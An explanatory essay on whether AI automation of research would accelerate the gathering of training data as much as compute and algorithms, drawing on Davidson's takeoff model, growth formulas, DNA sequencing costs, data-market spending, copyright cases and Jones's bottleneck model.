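# Would AI automation of research speed up data gathering as much as computing power and software?

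## Compute, software and data as inputs to AI progress

Building an artificial intelligence system takes three main inputs: compute, software and data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run the system. Forecasters use "software" to mean the algorithms and training methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Data is what the system learns from, such as text, images, recordings of people at work, and practice problems with checkable answers. Some forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate because people will invest more in chips and algorithms as AI becomes more valuable, and because AI will do a growing share of the research that improves them. They say much less about whether data gathering would speed up too.

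### What each input does

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a language model predicts how a stretch of text continues. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve similar predictions, repeating this process an enormous number of times. The data determines what there is to learn. The software includes the model's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Compute is the arithmetic this requires, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a floating-point operation as a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

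Developers have mostly scaled these inputs up together. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, traces the last decade of progress to the way neural networks improve smoothly as developers enlarge the model and the dataset in proportion. The returns diminish steeply, so each further step has needed a model and a dataset several times larger.

Forecasters often combine compute and software into one number, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They can do this because one can substitute for the other. A training method that gets the same result with half the computation helps a developer as much as doubling the number of chips. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the forecaster Tom Davidson roughly estimated how fast both had grown over the previous decade. The compute used in the largest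 training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so effective compute had grown about tenfold a year. Later forecasting models still use effective compute. *GATE* (2025), for instance, also uses it to calculate the share of work that AI can automate.

### Davidson's forecast

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson forecasts how long "takeoff" will last, meaning the time from when AI can automate a modest share of cognitive work to when it can automate all of it. He sets the starting point at 20% of cognitive tasks and admits that the figure is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% would be too low, since a one-off success such as automated driving might reach it. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could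 in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak but not the purely physical part of the repair. The report weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

Davidson's median guess was three years, with about a one-in-ten chance of less than four months and a one-in-five chance of more than ten years.

Two forces drive the result. One is rising human investment, meaning growth in the people, equipment and money that go into an input as AI becomes more valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how AI looks exciting in rigged demos, which attracts investors, whose money lets companies afford bigger training runs. The other force is incremental AI automation, in which AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in a field before it can do all of them. An AI that handles a fifth of a chip designer's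 tasks leaves the designer more time for the rest, so chips improve sooner, and the next AI gets more compute and can handle a larger share. Davidson multiplies the two effects, so if investment doubles the effort going into chip research and automation doubles it again, the total rises fourfold.

Two quantities describe how much automation can advance a field. The automated fraction, *f*, is the share of the field's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI performs. The non-cognitive share, *α*, is the weight in the field's output of equipment and physical work, which AI thinking cannot replace directly. Chip research needs machines to etch test wafers however good the designs are, so its *α* is above zero.

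### The missing term

In Davidson's framework the growth of effective compute has three parts: growth in spending on training runs, growth in the calculation a dollar buys, and growth in the quality of software. There is no term for data. Davidson is quite open about this, and "Ignores data/environment" is the first item on the slides' list of limitations. ("Environment" here means a practice task for a model.)

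Forecasts based on compute and software still include data implicitly. In a post on the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that under a standard rule for splitting compute between model size and data, a model three times as large trains on three times as much data and needs about ten times the compute. On that rule, anyone who forecasts a hundredfold rise in training compute has also assumed roughly ten times as much data. The rule applies to learning from existing text. When a model learns by attempting tasks, the supply of good tasks has to keep up instead. The software term probably includes improvements in data quality as well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the most recent long treatment of the subject, considers it quite plausible that much of the measured progress in algorithms came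 from better data. If so, past trends in effective compute relied on growing and improving data, and extending those trends assumes that this will continue.

Davidson's summary of the Open Philanthropy report discusses data only briefly. He writes that rising investment and AI automation would apply to data too, but that other parts of the analysis would not carry over, because the amount of high-quality data "isn't already doubling every 1-3 years". By contrast, the summary cites estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys was doubling every 2.5 years, and that algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was doubling every 10 to 16 months. Takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if data takes a long time to increase, or faster if data increases quickly, and Davidson draws no firm conclusion about which is more likely. But he expected takeoff to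 last about 30% longer than the model's output, partly because the model leaves out tasks such as gathering data.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by contrast, examined data scarcity as a possible limit on training runs, alongside electric power, chip manufacturing and unavoidable delays inside the computation. But this doesn't show whether data scarcity would ease faster once AI does much of the work.

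One question is whether rising investment and automation speed up data gathering at all, as they do progress in chips and algorithms. Investment presumably has some effect, since developers already buy data. A second question is whether AI would help less with data than with chips and algorithms. Davidson does not claim this in the summary, so it needs a separate argument. AI may help less because much data gathering seems to consist of waiting for someone to agree to something or for something physical to happen, and greater intelligence may not shorten the wait by much.

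The starting growth rate also matters, because a boost multiplies it. If growth becomes three times as fast, an input that doubles every two years will double every eight months, while one that doubles every twelve years will still take four years. How much this difference matters depends on whether compute can make up for the slower input. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework might have a combined gap in compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either.

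### Kinds of data gathering

Data gathering means obtaining information from outside the model by copying or licensing existing records, paying people to produce examples, or measuring the physical world. These are very different kinds of work, so AI automation may speed up some more than others.

Copying web text is the cheapest way to gather data. DePue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI, because people spent decades putting books, articles and discussions online for their own reasons. Companies, universities and government offices hold much more in archives that are not public. This material already exists, but developers have to get the owner's agreement to license it, or digitise what is only on paper, as Anthropic did with its book-scanning project.

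Other data has to be made by people. According to Forethought, OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Finished spreadsheets are common, but there are few records of how an expert builds one from scratch.

Models can also learn without demonstrations, through reinforcement-learning environments. In each environment, a model learns by attempting a task and being scored by an automatic or human-designed grader. The startup Mechanize builds difficult environments from real software systems. A model can attempt a task any number of times, but it may take hundreds or thousands of steps to get a single score. It also learns little more from a task once it can do it reliably, and DePue reports that developers are running short of hard tasks.

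User feedback is a by-product of people using AI. A programmer who accepts a suggested function and then rewrites half of it leaves a record of what was wrong with it. The economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* treats all data roughly this way, as task-specific and accumulating through ordinary economic activity. Such feedback can't be collected until the product exists, and the amount grows with the number of users.

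Other data comes from the physical world. To produce a robot demonstration, a person might steer a robot arm through folding a towel while a computer records the camera images and the movement of each joint. Forethought imagines a cheaper method in which workers wear head-mounted cameras as they do their jobs. Laboratory and field measurements range from the structure of a protein to the flow of a river. A reader commenting on DePue's essay chose the inside of a cell as the hard case, because the data is sparse and simulation can't replace it in a domain that isn't yet understood well enough to model.

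This list excludes synthetic data because a model or simulation generates it, so nobody has to gather it from outside. It still matters because it might substitute for the kinds of data on the list.

Forethought distinguishes three ways a developer can be short of data. The developer may need more quantity (more of what the dataset already contains, such as more pages like Wikipedia's), higher quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or wider coverage (skills the dataset doesn't show at all, such as operating the machines in a factory). Another trillion words of web text would add quantity but barely help a model learn to operate those machines. DePue thinks coverage is now the binding constraint, and guesses that leading models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally thorough data for each. This guess fits the pattern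 that AI became good earliest in areas where records were plentiful and public.

### Stock, flow and use

"Data is growing" can refer to three quantities. The data stock is all the data that exists. The data flow is the new data that people and instruments produce each year. Data use is the data that goes into a training run.

The total amount of data, the stock useful for training and the flow of new useful data are easily confused. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports in a single sentence that the world's data doubles every three to four years and that AI models are running out of it. Both can be true, because most of that data may be useless for training and a model can take in material faster than people write it. The Forum gives the example of a textbook. Once a model has absorbed it, there is nothing more to learn from it until the next edition, most of which will be the same. DePue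 similarly puts the stock of useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the flow of good new writing well below what larger training runs would need.

While much of the existing stock of data is still unused, developers can increase their data use far faster than new data appears. Suppose a developer trains on 1% of the usable stock and triples the amount every year. After four years it is using 81%, and during the fifth it uses up the rest. From then on, its data use can grow only as fast as new data appears, unless it reuses old data or finds a substitute. Rapid growth in data use is therefore poor evidence that anyone has become faster at *gathering* data, since it may only reflect a large unused stock.

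Any number of experiments can use the same dataset at the same time, whereas a chip running one experiment is unavailable for others. Forethought relies on this difference when it argues that research on algorithms can speed up without a matching increase in data.

### Experiments and real-world tests

Physical experiments raise the same question as data, and the two are hard to separate, since the purpose of an experiment is to get information that nobody has yet. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* lists both the availability of data and the need for real-world experimentation among the obstacles to automating science. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients get better, and a carmaker needs icy conditions to test how its software handles ice. AI might speed up research by choosing more informative trials, needing fewer of them, or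 reading the results in seconds, but patients would still take as long to recover.

Chip research also faces this limit. According to the Open Philanthropy report, hardware progress might be held back by the need for physical experiments even after AI can do every cognitive task, and software research might have to wait for costly computational experiments. Improving chips, algorithms and data therefore takes both cognitive work and work that reasoning cannot replace. If AI does help less with data, it will be because the second kind makes up a larger share of the work there.

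## The view that data gathering would accelerate in the same way

The two forces in Davidson's forecast should apply to data as well as to chips and algorithms. Investors will pay for whatever makes AI more valuable, and AI will take over whatever thinking it has learned to do. If developers run short of data, investors should spend more on gathering it, and AI should do more of the thinking involved. On this view, the forecast's lack of a data term is a gap in the modelling, not evidence about how fast data gathering would grow.

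Filling the gap would require only a small addition to the simulation behind the forecast. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of the simulation, its core is three production functions (formulas that turn inputs into output): one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each takes in equipment, human labour and effective compute, along with the current level of automation. Someone who holds this view would add a fourth function of the same form for data, and the disagreement would then be about what numbers to put in it.

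### Why effort would move to data

If a developer has plenty of chips but too little data, another thousand chips would improve its next model only slightly, while the right dataset might improve it a lot, so it should spend its next dollar on data. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson applies this reasoning to chip research, arguing that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on a training run could justify spending $500 billion on research that doubled the computation each dollar buys. Likewise, if a better dataset halved the compute needed to get the same model, a developer planning a $10 billion run could pay up to $5 billion for the dataset and still break even.

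In the full simulation, the tasks that AI can't yet do also become more valuable as the automated ones become cheap. Davidson compares this to health care and education, which have taken a growing share of the economy while farming's share has shrunk. If AI makes programming and chip design abundant, data that still needs people to gather it should take a growing share of AI budgets.

Data gathering may also have more room to grow than chip research, because it is a smaller field. Davidson expects spending on software research to grow faster than spending on chip research, partly because it too is smaller. In one of his historical comparisons, American spending on space research grew from a small base by about 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, roughly double the rate he expects for chip research. Scientists can also change fields quickly when they have a reason to. The number of papers related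 to covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, although Davidson doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the established experts.

AI could also automate part of data gathering, because much of the work is thinking, such as finding out which archives exist, deciding which missing skill to record next, writing practice tasks and their graders, or checking an expert's answers for mistakes. This would free people for the rest, like persuading an archive's owner to sell. If AI does 20% of the tasks, the same staff can put 25% more time into each remaining task, since 100 divided by 80 is 1.25. If it does 40%, they can put in 67% more. Davidson's guesses for AI research in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* are slightly higher, at speed-ups of about 1.3 and 1.8 times. That makes sense if AI also does more of the automated work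 than people used to do.

### From effort to progress

Davidson's model first combines people, AI and equipment into a single quantity, research input, and then converts this input into progress.

For software, research input is

I = L^(1−f) · C^f

where L is human labour, C is AI labour (measured by the effective compute that runs the AI workers) and f is the automated fraction. When f is 0, the formula reduces to I = L, and people do everything. When f is 1, it reduces to I = C. In between, the two multiply each other. With a quarter of the tasks automated, doubling the AI labour raises research input by about 19%, because 2 to the power 0.25 is 1.19. The gain is small because people still do three-quarters of the tasks, and extra AI workers can't help with those.

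Chip research also needs equipment, K, whose weight is the non-cognitive share, α:

I = K^α · L^((1−α)(1−f)) · C^((1−α)f)

Davidson sets α at 0.3 here, based on figures for research in general. At that value, doubling the AI labour in the same laboratories would raise research input by only about 62%, even if every cognitive task were automated.

For a given level of automation, the exponents become weights on growth rates, so research input grows at α times the growth rate of equipment, plus (1−α)(1−f) times that of human labour, plus (1−α)f times that of AI labour. Because AI labour grows much faster than human labour, even a modest f can greatly increase the growth of research input.

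The second step is a standard model from the economics of innovation, called semi-endogenous growth:

g(output) = r · g(input)

In this formula, g is a growth rate, and the input is cumulative research, meaning all the research that people and AI have ever done in the field. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times the output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew about 5.4% a year, while the amount of computation a dollar bought on graphics chips grew about 28% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 5.2. For algorithms, Davidson divides 52% growth in efficiency on ImageNet by 20% growth in research and gets about 2.5. He then halves this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get quick feedback on a benchmark and probably improve more slowly at training something nobody has trained before. The simulation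 lowers both values as the technology approaches its limits.

Because the input is cumulative, extra spending takes time to speed up progress. If yearly spending on chip research began to grow at 17% instead of its recent rate of about 5%, the formula would eventually give growth of 88% a year in calculation per dollar (5.2 times 17%). But Davidson expects a lag of more than ten years before growth reaches that rate, because the first few years of new spending would add little to decades of earlier research. A younger field would respond sooner. If most research on how to collect training data for AI is only a few years old, a burst of effort could quickly double the total. This possibility supports the view only if r for data is reasonably high, and Davidson gives no value for it.

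### When AI matters more than human investment

Davidson uses these formulas to work out when AI would add more to growth than rising human investment does. His figures apply after a moment he calls "wake up", when governments and large companies realise that AI could add trillions of dollars a year to the economy. They are assumptions from 2023, which he describes as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rates are continuous, so growth of 100% means multiplying by about 2.7 in a year, not by 2.

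| Activity | Growth in human investment | α | What AI adds if effective compute grows 100% | f at which AI adds more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 25% | 0 | f × 100% | 0.25 |
| Chip research | 17% | 0.3 | f × 70% | about 0.25 |
| Chip spending | 22% | 0.5 | f × 50% | about 0.45 |

In chip research, for example, AI adds 17.5% a year when it does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, just above the 17% from human investment. Chip spending has the highest threshold, mainly because Davidson models AI's effect on it through the whole economy, where he gives equipment half the weight. "Spending" here means the number of chips factories produce, since he leaves out price rises.

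These thresholds are probably too low, because the formulas above let the work AI can do substitute fairly easily for the work it can't, and the full simulation allows less substitution. Davidson suggests in a footnote that about 0.35 may be more realistic for software. But the thresholds fall if effective compute grows faster. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute to rise more than fivefold a year during takeoff. A fivefold annual rise is a continuous growth rate of about 160%. If AI labour grew at that rate, the software threshold would be only about 0.16.

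The same calculation works for data. The threshold for f is the growth rate of human investment divided by the product of (1−α) and the growth rate of AI labour. Suppose data gathering has the same α as chip research, 0.3, which may be generous. If human investment grew 25% a year, AI would become the larger source of growth once f reached about 0.36. At 50% a year, the threshold would be 0.71, and above 70% AI would never overtake human investment, even with every cognitive task automated. So if investment in data grows fast enough, data gathering would still accelerate, but human investment could remain the main cause for most of takeoff.

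To see how much automation matters overall, Davidson reran the simulation without its effects. In his central scenario, takeoff took 14 years instead of 5. In an aggressive scenario it took 0.9 years instead of 0.4, and in a conservative one 46.5 years instead of 27. He summarizes this as automation speeding up takeoff by about 2.5 times.

That figure doesn't automatically apply to data. It describes how fast developers cross a gap in effective compute, and Open Philanthropy's page for the report gives a best guess of 10,000-fold for the size of that gap. At a steady 100% a year, crossing it would take about nine years. Developers can cross it much faster in the simulation because AI helps to improve chips and algorithms, which in turn improve AI.

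I think the best argument for the view is that data gathering could benefit from this loop even if extra data does little to make data gathering faster. The AI workers that sort archives or write practice tasks run on the same chips as those that design algorithms, so if AI labour doubles in one field, it can double in the other.

### Collecting more and collecting better

Davidson divides growth in the world's computing power into more chips, which come from building more factories, and better chips, which researchers design to do more calculation each. Data gathering can likewise grow through production, which means collecting more data with existing methods, such as by hiring more accountants to record their work or buying more robot arms. It can also grow through research, which means inventing methods that get more data from the same people and equipment. Doubling all the inputs to production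 doubles the output straight away. The return to research depends on r, and could be far higher or far lower than the return to production.

Most data gathering today is production, so chip manufacturing is the closer comparison. Davidson had little direct evidence of how fast chip production could grow if buyers would pay almost anything, so he looked for rough parallels. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had grown 14% to 29% a year, depending on the period. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and doubling the number of factories in that time would mean growth of 14% to 35% a year. From these figures he settled on growth of 22% a year, and said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

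Some kinds of data production could probably expand faster than chip production. A chip factory depends on a long and complicated supply chain, while a developer can hire a hundred tax accountants within weeks. Davidson worries that new recruits to AI research may take years to contribute at the cutting edge, but this matters less when developers hire people for skills they already have. Collecting robot demonstrations seems more like making chips, because the robots, rooms and operators all have to increase together. A study that follows patients for five years takes longer than building a chip factory.

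An invented example shows what automation might add. Suppose people and equipment in data production both grow 25% a year, AI labour grows 100%, α is 0.3 and AI does half the cognitive tasks. Equipment then contributes 7.5 percentage points of growth, people about 9 and AI 35. Output grows about 51% a year and doubles every 16 months, compared with every 33 months without AI.

Davidson assumes a smaller speedup than this for chip production, with AI speeding up chip manufacturing only as much as it speeds up the economy as a whole. If automation raises world growth from 3% to 5%, chip production grows 24% a year instead of 22%. He calls this conservative, since companies would probably direct AI towards making chips if chips were scarce. Companies would have the same reason to direct AI towards gathering data if data were scarce.

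The comparison with chips also suggests that growth would come in a burst and then slow down. Davidson expects developers to increase the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run by about 75% a year, until there is little left to reallocate. Compute for that run grows 97% a year from these two sources at first, and 22% later. Developers can likewise raise their data use quickly until they run out of unused data, and must then wait for new data to be produced. New production also takes time to add much to the total. If new data equals 5% of the stock in the first year, and production doubles every year, the stock is only 35% larger after three years.

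Data gathering also faces a circular problem that chip manufacturing mostly avoids. AI labour helps only with tasks AI has learned to do, and learning them takes data. An AI that has seen few recordings of laboratory work may be of little use in deciding what to record next. If a lack of data keeps f low in a field, effective compute can grow very fast without speeding up data collection there much. The problem is smaller where collection mostly takes skills AI already has, such as programming an instrument or searching a catalogue.

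### The precedent of DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing, which reads the chemical letters in a genome, is the best-known case of research transforming data gathering. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost at the sequencing centres it funds. In 2001, reading a human-sized genome cost about $95 million. By late 2007 the cost had fallen to about $7 million, halving roughly every 20 months, similar to the historical pace of improvement in computer chips. Then the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and over the next four years the cost halved about every five months, to about $8,000.

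This is strong evidence that the cost of collecting data about the physical world can fall faster than the cost of computing. The drop happened before AI could do much of the research, and the data came from real measurements rather than simulations. If AI had been able to do half the cognitive work of designing those machines, they might well have been built sooner.

But the fall was uneven. Most of it came from one change of method, and from late 2015 to 2022 the cost dropped only from about $1,200 to about $500, halving roughly every five years. A forecaster who fitted r to the years from 2007 to 2011 would have been badly wrong about the next decade. Sequencing is also famous because it is exceptional. Reading the DNA became cheap, but researchers who want to connect genes to disease still have to recruit patients, get their consent and find out what happens to their health.

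For AI training data, a comparable invention might be a cheap way to record skilled manual work, or a program that turns any piece of software into thousands of practice tasks with reliable graders. The second looks easier to speed up because both the invention and the data collection happen on computers.

### Money already going into data

Investors and developers have begun to act as this view predicts. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises people to label and write training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal, so some of the price was for him and his colleagues rather than for data. The next month, Reuters reported that Scale's rival Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024.

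Spending on experts has grown especially fast. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade examples, announced in October 2025 that investors had valued it at $10 billion, five times its valuation that February. It said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, which comes to over $500 million a year. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement-learning environments, which provide graded tasks. Licences for existing text have cost less. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

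So money does move towards scarce data, and it did so well before AI could do most of the work of gathering it. But the same companies still spend far less on data than on chips and data centres. This may mean that data spending has a lot of room to grow, or that developers still get more from an extra dollar of compute, in which case data was not yet their scarcest input in 2025. Either way, a company's valuation measures what investors expect it to earn, and is only weak evidence of how much more data anyone is collecting.

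### Whether money buys more data or raises its price

Higher spending on data may mostly enrich its sellers instead of producing more of it. If only a few hundred people can write useful practice problems in some branch of mathematics, developers who bid against each other for them will pay more for the same problems. The owner of an archive can also double its price without adding anything to it. If two developers license the same archive instead of one, total spending doubles and each has more to train on, but the total stock of data stays the same.

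Davidson handles this by leaving out price rises. If the number of AI researchers stayed the same while their salaries doubled, he would count real investment as unchanged. His growth rates of 25%, 17% and 22% therefore refer to actual workers, equipment and chips, and aren't directly comparable with the growth of a data company's revenue. If payments to experts quadruple in two years while hourly pay doubles, the number of hours only doubles, so the real input grows 35% a year while payments grow 69%.

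How extra spending divides between higher pay and more hours of work depends on how readily people respond to higher pay. If a 1% rise in pay brings in 1% more hours, about half of the growth in spending goes into higher pay. If it brings in 3% more hours, only about a quarter does. The economic model *GATE* also includes adjustment costs for compute and other capital, because production capacity is hard to scale up quickly, and a data term would presumably need something similar. Some of the extra work may also be redundant. Davidson points out that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A thousand accountants recording similar tax returns would have the same problem.

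To illustrate the limits of money, Davidson wrote that someone who wanted to buy $100 billion of AI chips at the time couldn't, because Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue was only about $10 billion. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, that revenue was about $115 billion. Higher prices explain part of the rise, and some of the factory capacity had previously made other kinds of chip. Even so, the supply of AI chips grew far faster than 22% a year for several years. Much higher demand can overcome supply limits that seemed fixed, at least while there is capacity to divert from other uses.

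Developers need only a small fraction of the world's accountants, lawyers and programmers, most of whom don't currently produce training data, so higher pay should bring in many more hours of expert work from these large professions. It would bring in far fewer from a speciality with two hundred practitioners. High prices can't create more historical records, but they do give people a reason to digitise neglected ones, or to find a cheaper way of recording the same skills from scratch.

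## The view that AI would help less with data than with chips and software

Even someone who accepts that investment and automation would both speed up data gathering can expect automation to help it much less than it helps software research. Writing an algorithm is almost entirely thinking, while gathering data often also involves handling physical objects, working with people, waiting and getting permission, and faster thinking doesn't help much with those.

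According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson's simulation assumes that AI can take over cognitive tasks in chip and software research somewhat earlier than in the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already do about 40% of those in that research.

This assumption is easiest to defend for software. AI can learn from the great deal of code that programmers have put online, and the work involves almost no physical tasks. AI researchers also know their own jobs best, so they tend to automate those first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, add that AI research has many clear measures of success and that automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose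 from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Most of these advantages are missing in a hospital's tissue bank or a room where people train robots. The staff rarely publish detailed records of how they work, they may wait weeks to learn whether something worked, and few of them build AI. But some data gathering is much more like software research. Writing a practice task with an automatic grader is programming, so AI should speed it up about as much as it speeds up other programming.

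### Physical work and people

To record an hour of robot demonstrations, someone has to steer a robot for at least an hour. AI can plan the session and check the recordings, but a task such as folding a towel still takes as long. Laboratory work has many steps like this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives the example of designing a cancer drug. Researchers may use several kinds of microscopy and spectrometry to work out what a protein does, and must then test candidate drugs in cells, animals and people.

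In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes for simplicity that everything researchers do is cognitive, and suggests counting any manual work as part of the equipment. This probably makes little difference for chip research. For data gathering, it could raise the non-cognitive share, α, by a lot, since α would include the physical work of nurses drawing blood or technicians repairing sensors.

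Some data has to come from people because it is about people. AI can write a questionnaire about a drug's side effects and analyse the answers in seconds, but people still have to take the drug and answer the questions. Likewise, a developer who wants to know which of two explanations students find clearer has to show both to students.

Developers mostly buy expert demonstrations of skills that AI hasn't learned yet, so the demonstrations they need at any given time are the ones AI is worst at producing. Even if AI automates all the recruiting, scheduling and checking, a human surgeon or tax lawyer may still have to perform the task being recorded. Human demonstrations may eventually stop helping too because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people may struggle to produce useful ones for AI that is better than they are.

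### Waiting

Other data doesn't exist until something has happened. A farmer in a cold climate gets one harvest a year, and a bank may not find out for months that a payment was fraudulent. Chan and colleagues contrast this with AI research, where AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it helped. They suggest that progress in biology may depend more on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

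Having to wait for results delays data more than it limits the amount. A developer can run many studies at once, so if it starts ten times as many five-year studies this year, it will have ten times as many results in five years. But if takeoff lasts three years, which is Davidson's median guess, five-year studies that began when takeoff did would still be running when it ended.

AI could help more with gathering data on rare events. If a certain kind of engine fault happens once in 10,000 hours of running, monitoring 1,000 running engines will reveal one about every ten hours. AI could make it affordable to analyse all those recordings. Someone would still have to install the sensors, and the engines' owners would have to agree.

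### Permission

Copyrighted work is the best-known example of existing data that a developer may not be free to use. In the United States, a company can copy a work without permission if the copying counts as "fair use", which courts decide case by case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on this question. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books, including ones it had bought and scanned, but that fair use did not cover building a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

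The law on AI training was still unsettled in late 2026. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that on 29 September a federal appeals court had ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. But the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling did not settle the law for generative AI. The combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, described in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026), were still pending in November.

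These cases move slowly. Westlaw's owner sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeals court ruled more than six years later. AI can help lawyers write arguments faster, but judges still have to schedule hearings and reach decisions, and the losing side can appeal.

The effect on AI progress is easy to exaggerate. Developers kept training models during the lawsuits, and they won't need permission to train on books they have bought if other courts agree with Alsup. Obtaining books improperly can still be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims over pirated copies, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

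Favourable copyright rulings wouldn't help much with unpublished records, because their owners can refuse to share them. Patients and hospitals control access to medical records, and companies control access to their internal files. Even when an owner is willing to share, researchers may face a long process. Jones gives the example of an economist who wants to use confidential US Census data. The economist has to propose a project, get the Census Bureau's approval, work through a special data centre and complete a disclosure process for the results. AI could write the proposal and the statistical code in an afternoon, but the approval would still take as long as the officials needed, unless they also used AI to speed up their work.

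### A worked example

The formula for chip research gives a rough idea of how much this matters. AI adds (1−α) · f · g(C) to the growth of research input, where f is the automated fraction and g(C) is the growth rate of AI labour. This example is only an illustration, because α = 0.8 is an invented value for data gathering that is mostly physical work. Suppose AI labour grows 100% a year, while people and equipment both grow 17%, as Davidson assumes for chip research.

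| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| f at which AI adds more than the 17% from human investment | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| What AI adds when f = 0.5 | 35% a year | 10% a year |
| Time for total input to double when f = 0.5 | 18 months | 33 months |
| Time for total input to double when f = 1 | 11 months | 25 months |

Without AI, the input would take about four years to double. Full automation roughly halves that time when α is 0.8 and cuts it by more than three-quarters when α is 0.3. If α is above 0.83, AI never adds more than human investment does, because its contribution is less than 17% even at full automation.

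These results depend on how fast AI labour grows. If it grows by about 160% a year, roughly what Davidson expects during takeoff, AI overtakes human investment at an f of 0.53 when α is 0.8, and fails to overtake it only if α is above about 0.89. A very fast takeoff could therefore make up for some of the disadvantage.

However, the formula predicts a larger effect from AI than Davidson's full simulation does. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment could speed up chip research about a hundredfold but raise the output of the whole economy only about sixfold. The gain for data gathering that relies heavily on equipment might be closer to the economy's than to chip research's.

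The limit is stricter still when each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose researchers spend 15 months planning a study and analysing the results, and follow patients for five years in between. The study takes 75 months, and nobody can shorten the 60 months of follow-up, which make up 80% of the total. Even if AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the study would be at most 1.25 times as fast (75 divided by 60). AI that did this work only ten times as fast as people would already make the study 1.22 times as fast, so better AI would add almost nothing.

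### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones has developed a more general way to estimate how much AI could speed up a field. He divides research into many tasks and considers what share of them AI can do, how much better or cheaper AI is than people at those tasks (productivity), and how much slow tasks hold back the rest (the strength of bottlenecks). He represents the strength of bottlenecks with a number called θ (theta).

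θ determines how to average the tasks. Imagine a project with two equally important tasks, both of which start with an output of 1. If AI makes one of them a million times more productive, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000. This would be a field with no bottlenecks, where θ is 1. Jones thinks most research behaves more like the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the smaller number. The harmonic mean of 1 and a million is just under 2, however large the million becomes. In this case θ is −1.

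With θ at −1, Jones's results imply that progress per dollar can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*u*², where *u* is the share of current spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve. Jones starts from figures showing that about two-thirds of research and development spending goes to people and the rest to things such as machines and buildings. He then supposes that AI becomes infinitely productive at part of the work.

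| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending on the remaining tasks | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what people don't do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything people don't do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225 times |

Both rows assume AI is infinitely good at its tasks, so the increase from 4 to 225 comes entirely from widening the range of tasks. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can take over usually matters more than how well it does them. To speed a field up tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of what people now do, however capable it was.

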